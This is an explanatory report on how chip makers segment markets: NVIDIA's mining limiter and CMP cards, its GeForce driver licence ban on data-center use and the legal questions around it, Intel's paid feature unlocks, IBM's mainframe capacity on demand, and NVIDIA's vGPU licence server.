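Smith and Cutress compared the first four models of the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), NVIDIA's separate line for miners, with gaming cards that had no limit.

| Card | Hash rate (MH/s) | Power (watts) | MH/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 121 | 290 | 0.42 |
| RTX 3080 | 98 | 224 | 0.44 |
| RTX 3070 | 62 | 117 | 0.53 |
| RTX 3060 Ti | 60 | 120 | 0.50 |
| CMP 90HX | 86 | 320 | 0.27 |
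| CMP 50HX | 45 | 250 | 0.18 |
| CMP 40HX | 36 | 185 | 0.19 |
| CMP 30HX | 26 | 125 | 0.21 |

The comparison probably favors the gaming cards. Their figures come from Minerstat, a service for miners, who usually adjust their cards to use less power. The CMP figures are NVIDIA's own ratings, and MSI, one of the manufacturers, specifies that the hash rate is for standard clock speeds. Even so, the mining cards compare poorly. Smith and Cutress thought the 90HX would make financial sense only at about $600.

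It sold for much more, averaging $1,400 to $1,700 in 2021 according to Xing, or about $18 per MH/s at the midpoint. In the summer of 2021, resellers were charging about $17 per MH/s for an RTX 3080 without the limit. A miner could also sell the RTX 3080 to a gamer later, whereas the CMP cards would be nearly worthless once mining became unprofitable because they had no display outputs.

With the limiter halving its speed, an RTX 3080 mines at about 49 MH/s, and the 90HX mining card is 76% faster. Much of the mining line's appeal therefore depended on the limiter, and the line became less attractive when software recovered most of the speed.

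CMP sales rose and then collapsed. Xing gives revenue of $155 million, $266 million, $105 million and $24 million for the four quarters of NVIDIA's 2022 financial year, which ended in January 2022. NVIDIA had expected $400 million in the second quarter, according to that quarter's earnings call, and blamed the shortfall on lower mining profits. The August 2021 workaround came after that quarter ended, so it cannot explain the shortfall, though it may have contributed to the later decline.

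### Protecting gamers or dividing the market

NVIDIA's stated aim of keeping gaming cards for gamers also made commercial sense. Demand from miners rises and falls with cryptocurrency prices, and when miners leave, they sell their used cards cheaply in competition with new ones. Smith and Cutress recall that this hurt both NVIDIA and its rival AMD at the end of the previous mining boom.

The chips in the first CMP cards partly support NVIDIA's account. Casas and Mujtaba report in *NVIDIA's CMP Crypto Mining GPUs Detailed* that three of the four models used the older Turing design, so making them did not use up the newer chips in the RTX 30 cards. The fourth, the 90HX, used the newer design.

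The other reading is that the limiter was market segmentation, and that the gaming card was a damaged good, missing only the function miners would pay extra for. Smith and Cutress noted that NVIDIA had built its business on strictly separated markets, and that a separate product line for miners would let it charge them whatever they would pay without affecting the price for gamers.

The CMP 170HX is stronger evidence for this reading. This later model cost $4,000 to $5,000 and used the same core design as the A100, NVIDIA's data center chip for AI and scientific work. Xing tested the card and found that its memory ran at full speed, as mining requires. But on ordinary single-precision arithmetic, which many scientific programs rely on, it reached only about 1/32 of the speed the hardware should be capable of. Xing concludes that NVIDIA deliberately restricted the card. The restriction did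 not help gamers, who could not have used a card without a display output anyway. Its obvious effect was to stop customers from buying a mining card in place of a data center card.

AMD chose not to limit mining. In March 2021 one of its product managers said, "We will not be blocking any workload, not just mining for that matter." This was easier for AMD to promise because its newest cards mined more slowly. The best reached around 58 to 64 MH/s, because AMD had designed their memory system for games. PC Gamer's *AMD refuses to limit cryptocurrency mining* also questions whether AMD could have enforced a limit, since its Linux drivers are open source and anyone can change them.

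The best evidence of NVIDIA's motives comes from an earlier mining boom. In May 2022 NVIDIA settled a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case over its financial reports for two quarters of 2017. The case did not involve the limiter. NVIDIA's gaming revenue had grown by 52% and 25% from a year earlier in those quarters. The SEC found that the company had information that mining was a significant reason but did not tell investors, who wanted to know whether the growth would last. NVIDIA paid $5.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

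NVIDIA had launched an earlier line of mining cards in 2017. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022) reports that senior managers said internally that they wanted to capture demand from miners while sheltering the gaming business and protecting the supply of cards for gamers. Managers may have thought differently in 2021, but the plan then was much the same. The limiter segmented the market, and protecting gamers was one of the reasons for it, since a company can protect one group's supply by selling a separate product to the other group.

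CMP cards brought in a small share of NVIDIA's revenue. Sales over the four quarters totaled $550 million, about 2% of the $26 billion that Tom's Hardware reports for the company in 2021 in *SEC Fines Nvidia $5.5 Million for Insufficient Crypto Disclosures*. The line may have been more valuable to NVIDIA as a way of keeping used cards off the gaming market.

### Did the limiter make cards cheaper?

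NVIDIA predicted in May 2021 that the limit would get more cards to gamers "at better prices". *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* (Wilson, 2022), the closest study of prices, uses daily prices for four unused RTX 30 models on the resale site StockX from June to September 2021, when they sold for 154% to 257% of their launch prices.

Wilson starts from a simple model. If miners compete until none of them makes a profit, the most they will pay for a card is

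*C* = *a* × *H* × *E* × *T*,

where *H* is its hash rate, *E* is the price of Ether (Ethereum's currency), *T* is how long the card will be in use and *a* is the amount of Ether that each unit of hash rate earns. The prices of cards that miners are buying should therefore move with the price of Ether. If the buyers who set the price are gamers, there should be no such link.

This is roughly what Wilson found. The RTX 3080 and 3060 Ti offered the most hash rate for the money, and when Ether rose by 1%, their prices rose by 0.22% and 0.19%. The prices of the RTX 3070 and 3090 were not significantly related to Ether's. The 3090 was the most expensive of the four per unit of hash rate, which supports NVIDIA's decision not to limit it. Even for the RTX 3080, changes in Ether's price explained only about 8% of the daily changes in the card's price. When Wilson extended the data to December, the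 effect on the RTX 3080 fell to 0.15%, and the effect on the 3060 Ti disappeared.

The study does not isolate the effect of the limiter. Wilson used the full, unlimited hash rate for all four models. The study left out the RTX 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti, which had the limiter, mainly because they had only just gone on sale. StockX did not list the version of the RTX 3060 that Wilson would have needed. A test of the limiter would have to compare limited and unlimited versions of the same card.

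Wilson's model suggests how much the limiter could have done. The RTX 3080 sold for $1,661 on average. If miners were setting that price, halving the hash rate would halve what they were willing to pay, to about $830. That might have lowered resale prices considerably, unless gamers were willing to pay almost as much as miners. But $830 is more than the card's launch price of $699, so miners would still have bought any card they found in a shop for $699. Once software had restored the card to 70% of its full speed, they would have paid up to $1,163. The model leaves out electricity costs, which would make a limited card somewhat less attractive to miners than these figures imply.

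The limiter was on over 80% of the cards of this generation that NVIDIA shipped in the quarter to July 2021. TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* took this to suggest that most cards had gone to gamers, but the figure doesn't show who bought them. By early 2022 the limiter was on nearly all desktop cards of this generation, yet NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* still said the company had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand.

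Prices fell when mining became less profitable. Ethereum mining revenue had been declining since November 2021, and one index of graphics card prices dropped from an average of $760 in early December to $453 in mid-April 2022. The Block's *A look at the trends driving down GPU prices* (2022), which reports the index figures, attributes the fall to weaker demand from miners. Fortune (2022) reported that prices dropped by another 15% in May, as the crash in cryptocurrencies led miners to sell their cards. The limiter cannot easily explain this timing, because most new cards had carried it since the middle of 2021 and it was growing weaker as prices fell.

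Prices might have been even higher in 2021 without the limiter, but nobody has published a comparison that could settle this. Shilov judges that it "somewhat limited" the cards' appeal to miners. That is plausible for the months when a limited card mined at half or 70% of its full speed, but it does not show that gamers paid less.

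## Can a driver licence keep consumer graphics cards out of data centers?

In late 2017, about three years before the mining limiter, NVIDIA used its driver licence to restrict its consumer cards without changing how they worked. Under a new clause, the driver for its GeForce cards and its Titan cards, the most expensive in the consumer range, was "not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing, which in practice meant mining cryptocurrency. A company that wanted to run machine learning in a data center would have to buy NVIDIA's professional cards, then called Tesla, or buy from another maker.

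The Register's *Nvidia* (2018) put the price of a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer card, at $699 and that of a Tesla V100, a professional card, at over $9,000. The V100 was much faster, and about 20 times as fast at the very precise arithmetic that some scientific programs need. But a technician at an academic medical research facility told The Register that much of the data there did not need that precision. Customers like this facility had the most to lose from the clause, because the cheaper card was good enough for them.

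### The wording in 2017 and in 2026

The NVIDIA licence in force in 2026 is dated 25 February 2025, but the company's Singapore site still carried the older version in July 2026.

| | Older GeForce licence | Version of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use in data centers | Not licensed, except for blockchain processing | Not licensed |
| Cards covered | GeForce and Titan cards "owned by Customer" | GeForce and Titan cards "you own" |
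| Commercial hosting | Forbidden | Forbidden unless the licence expressly allows it |
| Bypassing technical limits | No separate ban | Forbidden |
| Customer sues NVIDIA | NVIDIA may suspend or end the licence | Licence ends automatically if the suit concerns the software |

The licence no longer has an exception for mining. Ethereum mining ended in 2022, so the exception had lost most of its purpose before it was removed. The licence still covers only cards the customer owns, which matters for rented machines. Someone who rents a server with a GeForce card and installs the driver on it does not own the card, so the licence does not cover that copy of the driver, whether or not the server is in a data center.

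Neither version defines "datacenter". Lambda Labs, which sells computers for machine learning, guessed in its post *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban* that a small rack in an office server room would not count and that a warehouse full of servers would. NVIDIA conceded to The Register that "there are many different types of data centers". It said they were typically larger than the small networks used for company and academic research, often had racks holding several servers, and gave many users access to cards that were always on. This description leaves it unclear whether many installations between an office rack and a warehouse would count.

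Lambda Labs also thought that the old terms still applied to drivers released before the change, which it dated to 30 November 2017. Owners could therefore keep using their cards in a data center if they never updated the driver. This would not help anyone who later bought a card too new for the old drivers.

### NVIDIA's explanation

NVIDIA said that it had never designed GeForce and Titan cards for data centers, where machines run around the clock in crowded racks, and that it wanted to discourage misuse. Its Tesla cards came with a three-year warranty for such work, business support and a guaranteed supply. These are good reasons for a data center to choose a Tesla card, but they do not explain why NVIDIA had to forbid using gaming cards there. It could have refused to honour the warranty on a gaming card that failed in a server. The technician at the medical research facility thought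 most places would accept that policy.

The mining exception fits NVIDIA's explanation poorly, because miners also run many cards day and night in hot, crowded rooms. Morris (2018), in Fortune, suggested that NVIDIA saw mining as a bubble and was happy to take the sales while they lasted, but had a longer-term interest in selling expensive chips for AI. A commenter quoted in HotHardware's *NVIDIA EULA Update Forbids GeForce GPUs In Data Centers* argued that NVIDIA let miners use cheap cards because they could easily buy from someone else, whereas it had no serious rival in machine learning. Under either explanation the clause is market segmentation, and both explain the exception better than NVIDIA's own does.

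NVIDIA also said it did not intend to stop researchers from using the cards for non-commercial work, or for other research below data center scale. Neither version of the licence contains that promise. The 2025 version replaces anything the two sides told each other before, so a university would be unwise to rely on a press statement from 2018.

### How a free driver restricts a card that someone owns

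NVIDIA sells the card outright, and the older licence states that it does not affect that sale. The restriction works because the card is of little use without its driver, which NVIDIA provides for free but licenses only for some uses. A company may therefore own 100 GeForce cards in a data center but have no right to run the driver there.

Unlike the mining limiter, the clause has no technical enforcement. NVIDIA has not announced a driver check that would detect a data center, and a card installed in one runs at full speed.

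### Breach of contract or copyright infringement

NVIDIA's options against such a company depend on whether the clause is a condition or a covenant. Google's open-source site defines a covenant as an unqualified promise to do or not do something. A condition limits the permission itself. Suppose a photographer lets a magazine print a picture, and the magazine promises to send a free copy. If it forgets, it has broken a covenant, but it was still allowed to print the picture. If the photographer allowed the picture only in the June issue and the magazine prints it in July, it has infringed copyright because it had no permission to print it then.

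The model-railway case *Jacobsen v. Katzer* shows why this matters for software that costs nothing. Robert Jacobsen managed a group that wrote free software for controlling model trains. A competitor used some of the group's files without giving the credits that the licence required. The trial court considered this at most a breach of contract, but in 2008 the appeals court for the Federal Circuit held that terms like these could be conditions. According to Brooks Pierce's *Federal Circuit Says "Open Source" Licenses Are Enforceable Under Copyright Law*, a copyright claim made it easier for Jacobsen to get an injunction (a court order to stop) and could bring attorneys' fees and statutory damages. Statutory damages are set by law, and a copyright holder can claim them without proving a loss.

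In a contract case, NVIDIA would normally have to prove what the breach cost it. The driver is free, so the loss would have to be the profit on a professional card the customer did not buy. The customer could argue that it would have bought from AMD instead. Copyright remedies avoid that argument, but courts do not grant them automatically. When *Jacobsen* went back to the trial court, the judge still refused to order the competitor to stop distributing the software, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2009).

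NVIDIA's clause reads more like a condition than a covenant because "not licensed for" describes where the permission ends, though the 2025 version adds "You agree that" in front. Adams Drafting's *Another Reason Why It's Important to Distinguish Between Conditions and Obligations* quotes a similar opening from the terms in *MDY v. Blizzard*, a dispute over automated play in an online game, where the Ninth Circuit found only covenants. But Blizzard's players had agreed not to do certain things, while NVIDIA's customers agree that their permission does not extend to data centers.

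In the Ninth Circuit, a customer who breaks a licence condition infringes copyright only if they also do something that requires the copyright holder's permission, such as copying or altering the program, as Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions Versus Contract Covenants* (2011) explains. The circuit includes California, where NVIDIA's licence sends most disputes that reach a court. Downloading the driver onto a server in a data center makes a copy. But if a company installs the driver in its office and later moves the computer to a data center, the only new copy is the temporary one made in the computer's memory each time the driver runs.

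The judges did not accept that such a temporary copy was enough for infringement. They feared that software companies could otherwise turn any use they disliked into infringement. Ard objects in *Notice and remedies in copyright licensing* that the judges accepted that running a program copies it, but never clearly explained why a limit on that copying should not count. A company that moved its computers after installing the driver would have a reasonable but uncertain defence.

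The licence ends automatically, without notice, if the customer breaks any of its terms, and the customer must then destroy every copy of the driver. So even if the data center clause were only a promise, NVIDIA could argue that any copy made after the breach was unlicensed.

### The bans on hosting and on bypassing limits

The licence does not define "datacenter", but its ban on "commercial hosting services" covers some of the cases this leaves unclear. Someone who rents out four gaming cards from a garage could plausibly argue that the garage is not a data center, but would find it much harder to argue that renting them out with NVIDIA's driver is not commercial hosting.

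The 2025 version also forbids customers to "bypass, disable, or circumvent any technical limitation" in the software, or its encryption, security or authentication mechanisms. The older licence banned modification and reverse engineering but had no separate term against circumvention. The new term would cover a tool like the ones miners used against the limiter, even if the tool left NVIDIA's files unchanged. It would also cover bypassing the driver's checks on features that NVIDIA sells separately, such as software for sharing a card among virtual machines. NVIDIA therefore has a contractual claim against customers who bypass limits that exist purely for pricing, whether or not anti-circumvention law protects those limits.

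### What the clause protects in 2026

The RTX 5090 is NVIDIA's top GeForce card. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell uses the same chip design and comes in a server edition for data centers. In June 2026 the median price of an RTX 5090 was $4,299, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*. That month NVIDIA raised the price of the RTX PRO 6000 to $13,250, as Liu (2026) reported in *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell GPU pricing to $13,250*. That price is for the workstation edition, which the clause does not cover, but NVIDIA lists the same amount of memory and connection for both editions. The other figures for the professional card come from NVIDIA's datasheet, *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* (2025).

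| | RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|---|
| Price, June 2026 | $4,299 | $13,250 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory speed | 1,792 GB/s | 1,597 GB/s |
| Processing cores | 21,760 | 24,064 |
| Connection | PCIe 5.0 x16 | PCIe 5.0 x16 |

The professional card costs about three times as much as the gaming card and has three times the memory, so the price per gigabyte is almost the same, at $138 for the professional card and $134 for the gaming card. A company whose AI model needs 96 GB on one card is paying for a real difference in hardware. Three gaming cards have the same total memory, but the company would have to split the model between them. Neither card has NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct link between chips, so the parts of the model would have to exchange data over PCIe, which is slower.

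If the job fits in 32 GB, the company pays $8,951 more for 11% more cores and somewhat slower memory. The server edition has other advantages. NVIDIA's *Where AI and Graphics Converge* describes a fanless card built to run continuously in a server. Customers can divide it into four isolated parts, and it supports confidential computing. NVIDIA offers neither feature on the RTX 5090. The two cards share a chip design, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the gaming card is incapable of these features or NVIDIA has switched them off. Either way, the licence matters only to customers who would be content without the server edition's extras.

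For those customers, the clause acts like the lock on the damaged chip in the earlier example, except that there is nothing to repair. Customers who get round it risk legal trouble and the loss of NVIDIA's goodwill. A company that chose 100 gaming cards would save about $895,000, so NVIDIA's threat has to be fairly credible to deter it.

The price gap between the professional and consumer cards has changed quickly during the memory shortage. By mid-August NVIDIA was charging $16,000 for the professional card, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell price to a staggering $16,000*. A month later the RTX 5090 had sold out at ordinary online retailers, and third-party sellers wanted $6,500 to $9,500 for one. The clause protects much less at those prices.

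The licence matters even less for NVIDIA's largest data center chips. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing Reuters, reported that NVIDIA expected to charge Chinese customers about $27,000 for an H200. That chip has NVLink and much faster memory than any gaming card, so customers who train large models have technical reasons to pay for it.

### Enforcement

NVIDIA began to enforce the clause within weeks. Sakura Internet, a large Japanese hosting company, rented out servers with Titan X cards. In December 2017 it told customers that it had received a written notice from NVIDIA, which TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment in Data Centers* (2017) reproduces in machine translation. NVIDIA claimed that downloading the GeForce driver to these servers under the new terms infringed its copyright. The claim relied on copying, which is also where NVIDIA's argument would be strongest in the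 Ninth Circuit. Sakura stopped taking new orders for the Titan X servers while it consulted experts, but kept offering servers with Tesla cards.

NVIDIA told The Register that when it learned of an unlicensed use, it would try to understand the customer's reasons and look for a way to meet their needs. It asked anyone unsure about their use to contact its enterprise sales department. This approach may be more useful than a lawsuit to a company that wants to sell more professional cards.

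No court is known to have ruled on the clause, so its legal force is untested. The licence makes a ruling less likely because it requires private arbitration for most disputes unless the customer opts out within 30 days, though either side can still ask a court for an injunction to protect its intellectual property. A customer who sues NVIDIA over the driver also loses the right to use it, which is a serious deterrent for a business that depends on NVIDIA cards. One commenter on TechPowerUp's article expected NVIDIA to avoid the courts and use its other contracts with cloud companies as leverage.

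Cloud companies such as RunPod and Vast.ai have openly rented out GeForce cards by the hour for years. They may have private agreements with NVIDIA, or NVIDIA may not think them worth pursuing. If NVIDIA is only tolerating them, it could still enforce the licence against them later, because under the licence a delay in enforcing a term does not waive it.

A company could also try to avoid NVIDIA's licensed driver. In 2022 NVIDIA published the source code for the part of its Linux driver that runs in the core of the operating system, and the current licence generally leaves open-source components under their own terms. But the libraries that run CUDA, the programming system that much AI software depends on, are still proprietary. A data center could use the independent driver Nouveau for graphics and some other calculations, but Nouveau can't run CUDA, so the data center would have to give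 up much of the software that made NVIDIA's cards attractive for machine learning.

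## What happened when chip makers charged to unlock features already in the chip?

A chip maker can sell a chip with some features switched off and charge extra to switch them on. Intel tried this with home computers in 2010 and with servers from 2023, and gave up both times. IBM has done it with mainframes for more than twenty years, and NVIDIA has charged for virtual graphics cards in a similar way since at least 2016.

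### Intel's $50 upgrade card

In September 2010, a shopper at Best Buy, an American electronics chain, found a $50 card sold as an upgrade for the processor in a Gateway desktop computer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Charging $50 to Unlock CPU's Full Features*. The processor was the $99 Pentium G6951, which was almost identical to the existing G6950. According to TechPowerUp's *Intel Wants $50 for Software Unlock of CPU Features* (2010), chips of this design had 4 MB of cache, the fast memory that holds data the processor will soon need again, but Intel turned off 1 MB of it in the Pentiums. The card turned it back on and enabled Hyper-Threading, which lets each of the chip's two cores work on two streams of instructions at once.

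The owner scratched a coating off the card to reveal a key, ran a small program from Intel, typed in the key and restarted the computer. Intel officials said they wanted to let people upgrade a PC without hiring a professional, eWeek reported. At first Intel sold the cards only in parts of the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Spain, according to Ubergizmo's *Intel Processor Performance Upgrade Card Boosts Your Chip For $50* (2010).

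Anyone who wanted these features from the start was better off buying a Core i3, the next processor up. WikiChip's *Upgrade Service* cites a reviewer's point that it cost only about $15 more than the Pentium. The Pentium and the upgrade card together cost $149, compared with about $114 for the Core i3. In 1991, Intel's 486SX and its upgrade also cost far more together than the full version of the chip.

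WikiChip argues that critics misunderstood the service, which was for people who found after a few years that their computer was too slow. For them, $50 was less than the price of a new processor, and in many laptops and tablets the owner can't replace the processor. Intel also hadn't taken Hyper-Threading away from Pentium buyers, since no other Pentium of that design had it.

Eleven months later, Intel extended the service to three newer processors, according to 3DTested's *Intel Releases 3 "Upgrade Cards" for Sandy Bridge*. TechRadar's *'Widely panned' is an understatement! Intel kills pay-as-you-go hardware upgrades* reports that the press and enthusiasts were hostile and that Intel soon discontinued the service, though it wrongly says the service covered only one model. The bad reviews alone probably did not end the service, since Intel added three processors after they appeared. Low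 sales are another possible reason, but outsiders can't tell without sales figures.

### The features Intel switched off in its server chips

Intel returned to the idea with its Xeon server processors. *Intel Software Defined Silicon* (Box, 2022), an Intel engineer's note to Linux developers, described a way to activate extra features after a chip had left the factory. Intel later renamed the scheme Intel On Demand, introduced it with the fourth generation of Xeon Scalable processors in January 2023, and kept it for the fifth.

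Most of the features were accelerators, parts of the chip that do one kind of work faster than its general-purpose cores. *Using Intel® on Demand* (2024), Lenovo's guide for its server owners, describes most of them.

| Feature | What it does |
|---|---|
| QuickAssist Technology | Encrypts and compresses data |
| Dynamic Load Balancer | Manages queues of work for the cores |
| Data Streaming Accelerator | Moves data between memory, storage and network |
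| In-Memory Analytics Accelerator | Speeds up database queries |
| Software Guard Extensions, 512 GB | Keeps programs and data in encrypted areas of memory |
| Virtual RAID on CPU (fifth generation) | Combines several drives, for example to keep a second copy of the data |

Intel sold some of these in bundles, such as its Communications and Storage Suite, which combined the first three. Instead of using On Demand, a customer could pay more upfront for a Xeon with everything already enabled, according to Killian in *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*.

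Intel offered two ways to pay. Under the activation model, customers paid once for a permanent licence, either when ordering the server or later. Under the consumption model, they paid according to use, through a server maker or hosting company such as HPE, Lenovo or phoenixNAP. Intel argued this would let businesses treat some of the cost as a running expense instead of an investment.

### How a licence switched on a feature in one processor

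Each licence worked on a single processor. On a Lenovo server, a customer who bought an upgrade after delivery went through these steps:

1. The customer read the processor's unique number, called the Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN), using the server's management software.
2. Lenovo sent an authorization code by email. The customer entered it on Lenovo's website with the PPIN and the server's serial number, and the site produced an activation key, which the customer downloaded and loaded onto the server.
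3. The server wrote an authentication key certificate into permanent memory on the processor. The processor would use this certificate to check whether a licence was genuine.
4. The server then sent the licence itself, called a capability activation payload. It contained the PPIN, codes for the features to enable, a licence number and a marker for one-time or metered use, and it carried a digital signature.
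5. The processor checked the signature against the certificate. If the licence was genuine and the PPIN matched, the processor stored the licence.
6. The customer cut the power to the server and started it again, and the feature became available.

The signature works as it does in signed firmware, except that it protects a permission for one particular chip. Changing the PPIN in a licence to use it on a second processor would have invalidated the signature. Guessing was also impractical, because the processor accepted only a limited number of failed attempts before someone cut the power.

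Lenovo also required all the processors in one server to have the same On Demand features, so the owner of a two-processor server needed two licences.

For metered licences, the processor kept one counter for the time it had been switched on and one for each paid feature, normally in seconds. According to Intel's developer documents (2022), the processor could also prove that these readings came from genuine On Demand hardware. This is remote attestation, which NVIDIA's H100 also supports, used here to help a supplier prepare a bill.

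A reader of Tom's Hardware's *Intel Finalizes 'Intel on Demand' Pay-As-You-Go Mechanism for CPUs* argued that if Intel could enable features at will, it could also disable them, raise prices or stop people from buying used processors. The published design only partly supports this concern. The customer's own software delivered the licence, so Intel had no direct connection to the chip, and none of Intel's documented commands removes a licence. But each stored licence had a marker for whether it was valid, so the format at least allowed for licences that stopped working.

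Owners depended on the vendor when a processor failed. To move its unlocked features to a replacement, they had to enter the identification numbers (PPINs) of both the old and new processors on Lenovo's website and get a new key. Lenovo told customers to read the faulty processor's PPIN before removing it.

### Why did Intel drop On Demand?

Intel archived the project's public code repository on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot. Intel also removed most of its web pages about On Demand. It announced neither change, but the Linux news site Phoronix noticed both. Tom's Hardware concluded in *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* that Intel had abandoned the scheme.

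The archived repository is weak evidence by itself, because Intel was restructuring and cutting costs at the time and archived many other open-source projects, as Tom's Hardware reported separately. Killian's finding that On Demand was missing from the newer Xeon 6 and Xeon 600 series is better evidence. Intel began selling Xeon 6 in 2024, so it had left the scheme out of new products more than a year before it archived the code.

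Intel has not said why it ended On Demand, so the published explanations are reporters' inferences. TechPowerUp's *Intel Kills Pay-to-Use "Software Defined Silicon" Initiative* suggests that the largest cloud companies saw little sense in paying again for chips they had already bought. TechRadar says more firmly that cloud companies refused to pay the fees, but it names none of them and credits TechPowerUp for the story, so it is not an independent source. Killian thinks the likely reason is that the scheme was unpopular. Tom's Hardware said it was unclear whether On Demand ever had many customers.

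Customers may also have had little interest in the accelerators. An accelerator helps only programs written to use it, and programmers have less reason to support it if it is switched off in many of their users' chips. The lock may therefore have reduced demand for the features Intel was trying to sell.

Competition could also have contributed. Another reader of the 2022 article pointed out that AMD was already taking server customers from Intel and could use On Demand's unpopularity to win more, but thought AMD would probably copy the scheme instead.

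The best defence of On Demand in that discussion was that chip makers had disabled working parts of cheaper chips for over twenty years, and On Demand differed only in letting owners turn some of them back on. The option to upgrade does no harm to a customer who would have bought the cheaper chip anyway. QuickAssist fits this argument because, according to Fischer in *Intel On Demand*, Intel had previously included it only in certain processors. But the argument fails if makers, hoping to sell upgrades, disable features they would otherwise have left on. In the earlier example with 20 data centers and 80 gamers, everyone would likewise have got the full chip if the maker had been unable to sell a damaged one.

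### IBM's dormant processors

Many banks, insurers and governments keep their central records on large computers called mainframes. IBM delivers its mainframes with more processors than the customer has paid to use, and charges to activate the rest. IBM's *zSeries 990 Technical Guide*, for a mainframe that went on sale in 2003, already explains how customers can temporarily turn on "unowned" processors.

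IBM does the same with its smaller Power servers. Hertvik (2012), in *Admin Alert*, gives the example of a customer who buys an eight-processor machine and activates five processors, leaving three for future growth. Activation is expensive, so IBM lets customers try the extra processors before paying for them.

IBM's *Capacity on Demand User's Guide* (2025) covers the current mainframe, the z17. Customers can order an upgrade on IBM's website, download it as a small record and install it while the machine keeps working. They have several options:

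- A permanent upgrade costs a single fee, at a price the customer has negotiated with IBM.
- On/Off capacity covers busy periods, such as the end of the financial year. IBM charges for each 24 hours, or the customer pays in advance with tokens.
- Backup capacity replaces another machine in an emergency.

A token pays for one unit of processing capacity for one day. In an example from IBM (2012), a customer who wants 86 extra units for 300 days needs 86 × 300 = 25,800 tokens. When a temporary upgrade expires or its days run out, the mainframe automatically turns off the extra processors.

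Unlike Intel's customers, IBM's have a reason to leave processors off. Companies that sell mainframe software, including IBM, often base their charges on the machine's total active capacity. Turning on every processor all year would raise those charges even if the processors cost nothing. A retailer that is busy only in December may therefore prefer to keep most of the machine off until then, and would also avoid installing new hardware that it needs for only a few weeks.

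However, buying a permanent upgrade can make an owner pay more than intended for temporary capacity. IBM sells the same processors at four speed levels, and a mainframe's capacity number combines the speed level with the number of processors. A "635", for example, has 35 processors at the second-highest level. Suppose its owner is temporarily using four more and then buys a permanent upgrade to a "736", which has 36 processors at the highest level. The mainframe also moves the remaining temporary processors to the higher speed, which raises its total capacity by 47%. To avoid the extra charge, IBM advises owners to reduce temporary capacity before upgrading.

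IBM also restricts how customers use capacity they have bought outright. Under its Flexible Capacity offering, a company can move capacity between its own mainframes at different sites, for example to prepare for a hurricane. The mainframes must be in the same country, and the company must finish moving its work within 24 hours. Each machine's capacity can be changed up to 12 times a year. To check compliance, IBM requires a record of every change, which the machine sends automatically within 24 hours or the customer uploads in a monthly file. For machines with no connection to its support system, IBM offers a separate version of On/Off capacity.

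### NVIDIA's licence server

A reader of Tom's Hardware's article about the end of On Demand commented that not even Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, charged for features this way. Another replied that NVIDIA has a licence server for virtualization. NVIDIA's virtual GPU (vGPU) software divides a physical card among several virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one real computer. An office can use it to give many employees a graphics desktop from one server, and a data center can split an AI chip among several projects.

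Each virtual machine needs a licence. The customer buys a pool of licences and gets a configuration file from NVIDIA's licensing system. The virtual machines use this file to find the licence server, which either NVIDIA can run or the customer can run in their own data center. By default, a virtual machine borrows a licence when it starts and returns it when it shuts down.

NVIDIA's early software, for its Tesla M6 and M60 cards, immediately limited an unlicensed virtual machine's screen to 1280 × 1024 pixels and 3 frames per second, according to NVIDIA's *GRID Licensing*. Later versions allow some time to fix a licensing problem. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* gives exact limits for version 16 of the graphics software, and NVIDIA's *Licensing* covers the current software for AI and other computing.

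| Time without a licence | Graphics, version 16 | AI and other computing |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 minutes | Full performance | Full performance |
| 20 minutes to 24 hours | 15 frames per second, and slower CUDA programs | Slowed to an idle level |
| After 24 hours | 3 frames per second, and CUDA stops working | Slowed to an idle level |

A desktop is barely usable at 3 frames per second, and a card that computes at an idle level has no practical use for AI work. If a licensed virtual machine for computing loses contact with the licence server, it keeps full performance for seven days by default. Performance returns as soon as the machine gets a licence again. NVIDIA updated its licensing guide in November 2026, and its latest instructions for graphics keep the steps at 20 minutes and 24 hours.

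The software checks for a licence only in some uses. It checks when a company assigns a whole card to one virtual machine for professional 3D graphics. If the company uses the same arrangement for ordinary office programs, NVIDIA's terms still require a licence, but the software does not enforce this, and NVIDIA's status tool shows the product as licensed even if the machine has never borrowed a licence. NVIDIA may have judged that a technical lock was worth the trouble for professional graphics customers and that a contract was enough for the others.

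NVIDIA's customers pay for more than unlocking a feature. The vGPU software divides the card so it can be shared, and NVIDIA has to keep the software compatible with many operating systems. In that respect it resembles ordinary business software. But the license check also applies to professional graphics on a card that nobody is sharing, and failing it slows the card rather than only disabling the sharing software.

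These licences are also short-term. In a sample report NVIDIA published, a virtual machine using an H100 has a licence on 17 June 2025 that expires the next day. This arrangement already resembles the expiring operating licences proposed for AI chips.

### Why did only two of the schemes last?

| | Upgrade Service | On Demand | IBM capacity on demand | NVIDIA vGPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Home PC owners | Companies with servers | Companies with mainframes | Companies using virtual machines |
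| Main alternatives | Core i3 for about $15 more | Fully enabled Xeon, or AMD | Moving programs off the mainframe | Unshared cards for computing, or another maker |
| Known before sale? | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | Ended | Ended | Still sold | Still sold |

IBM's customers have paid to activate processors for over twenty years, so some buyers will pay extra for hardware they already have. A popular explanation for Intel's failures is that people refuse to pay this way, and Killian writes that they will always recoil from it. This may be true of people shopping for a home computer.

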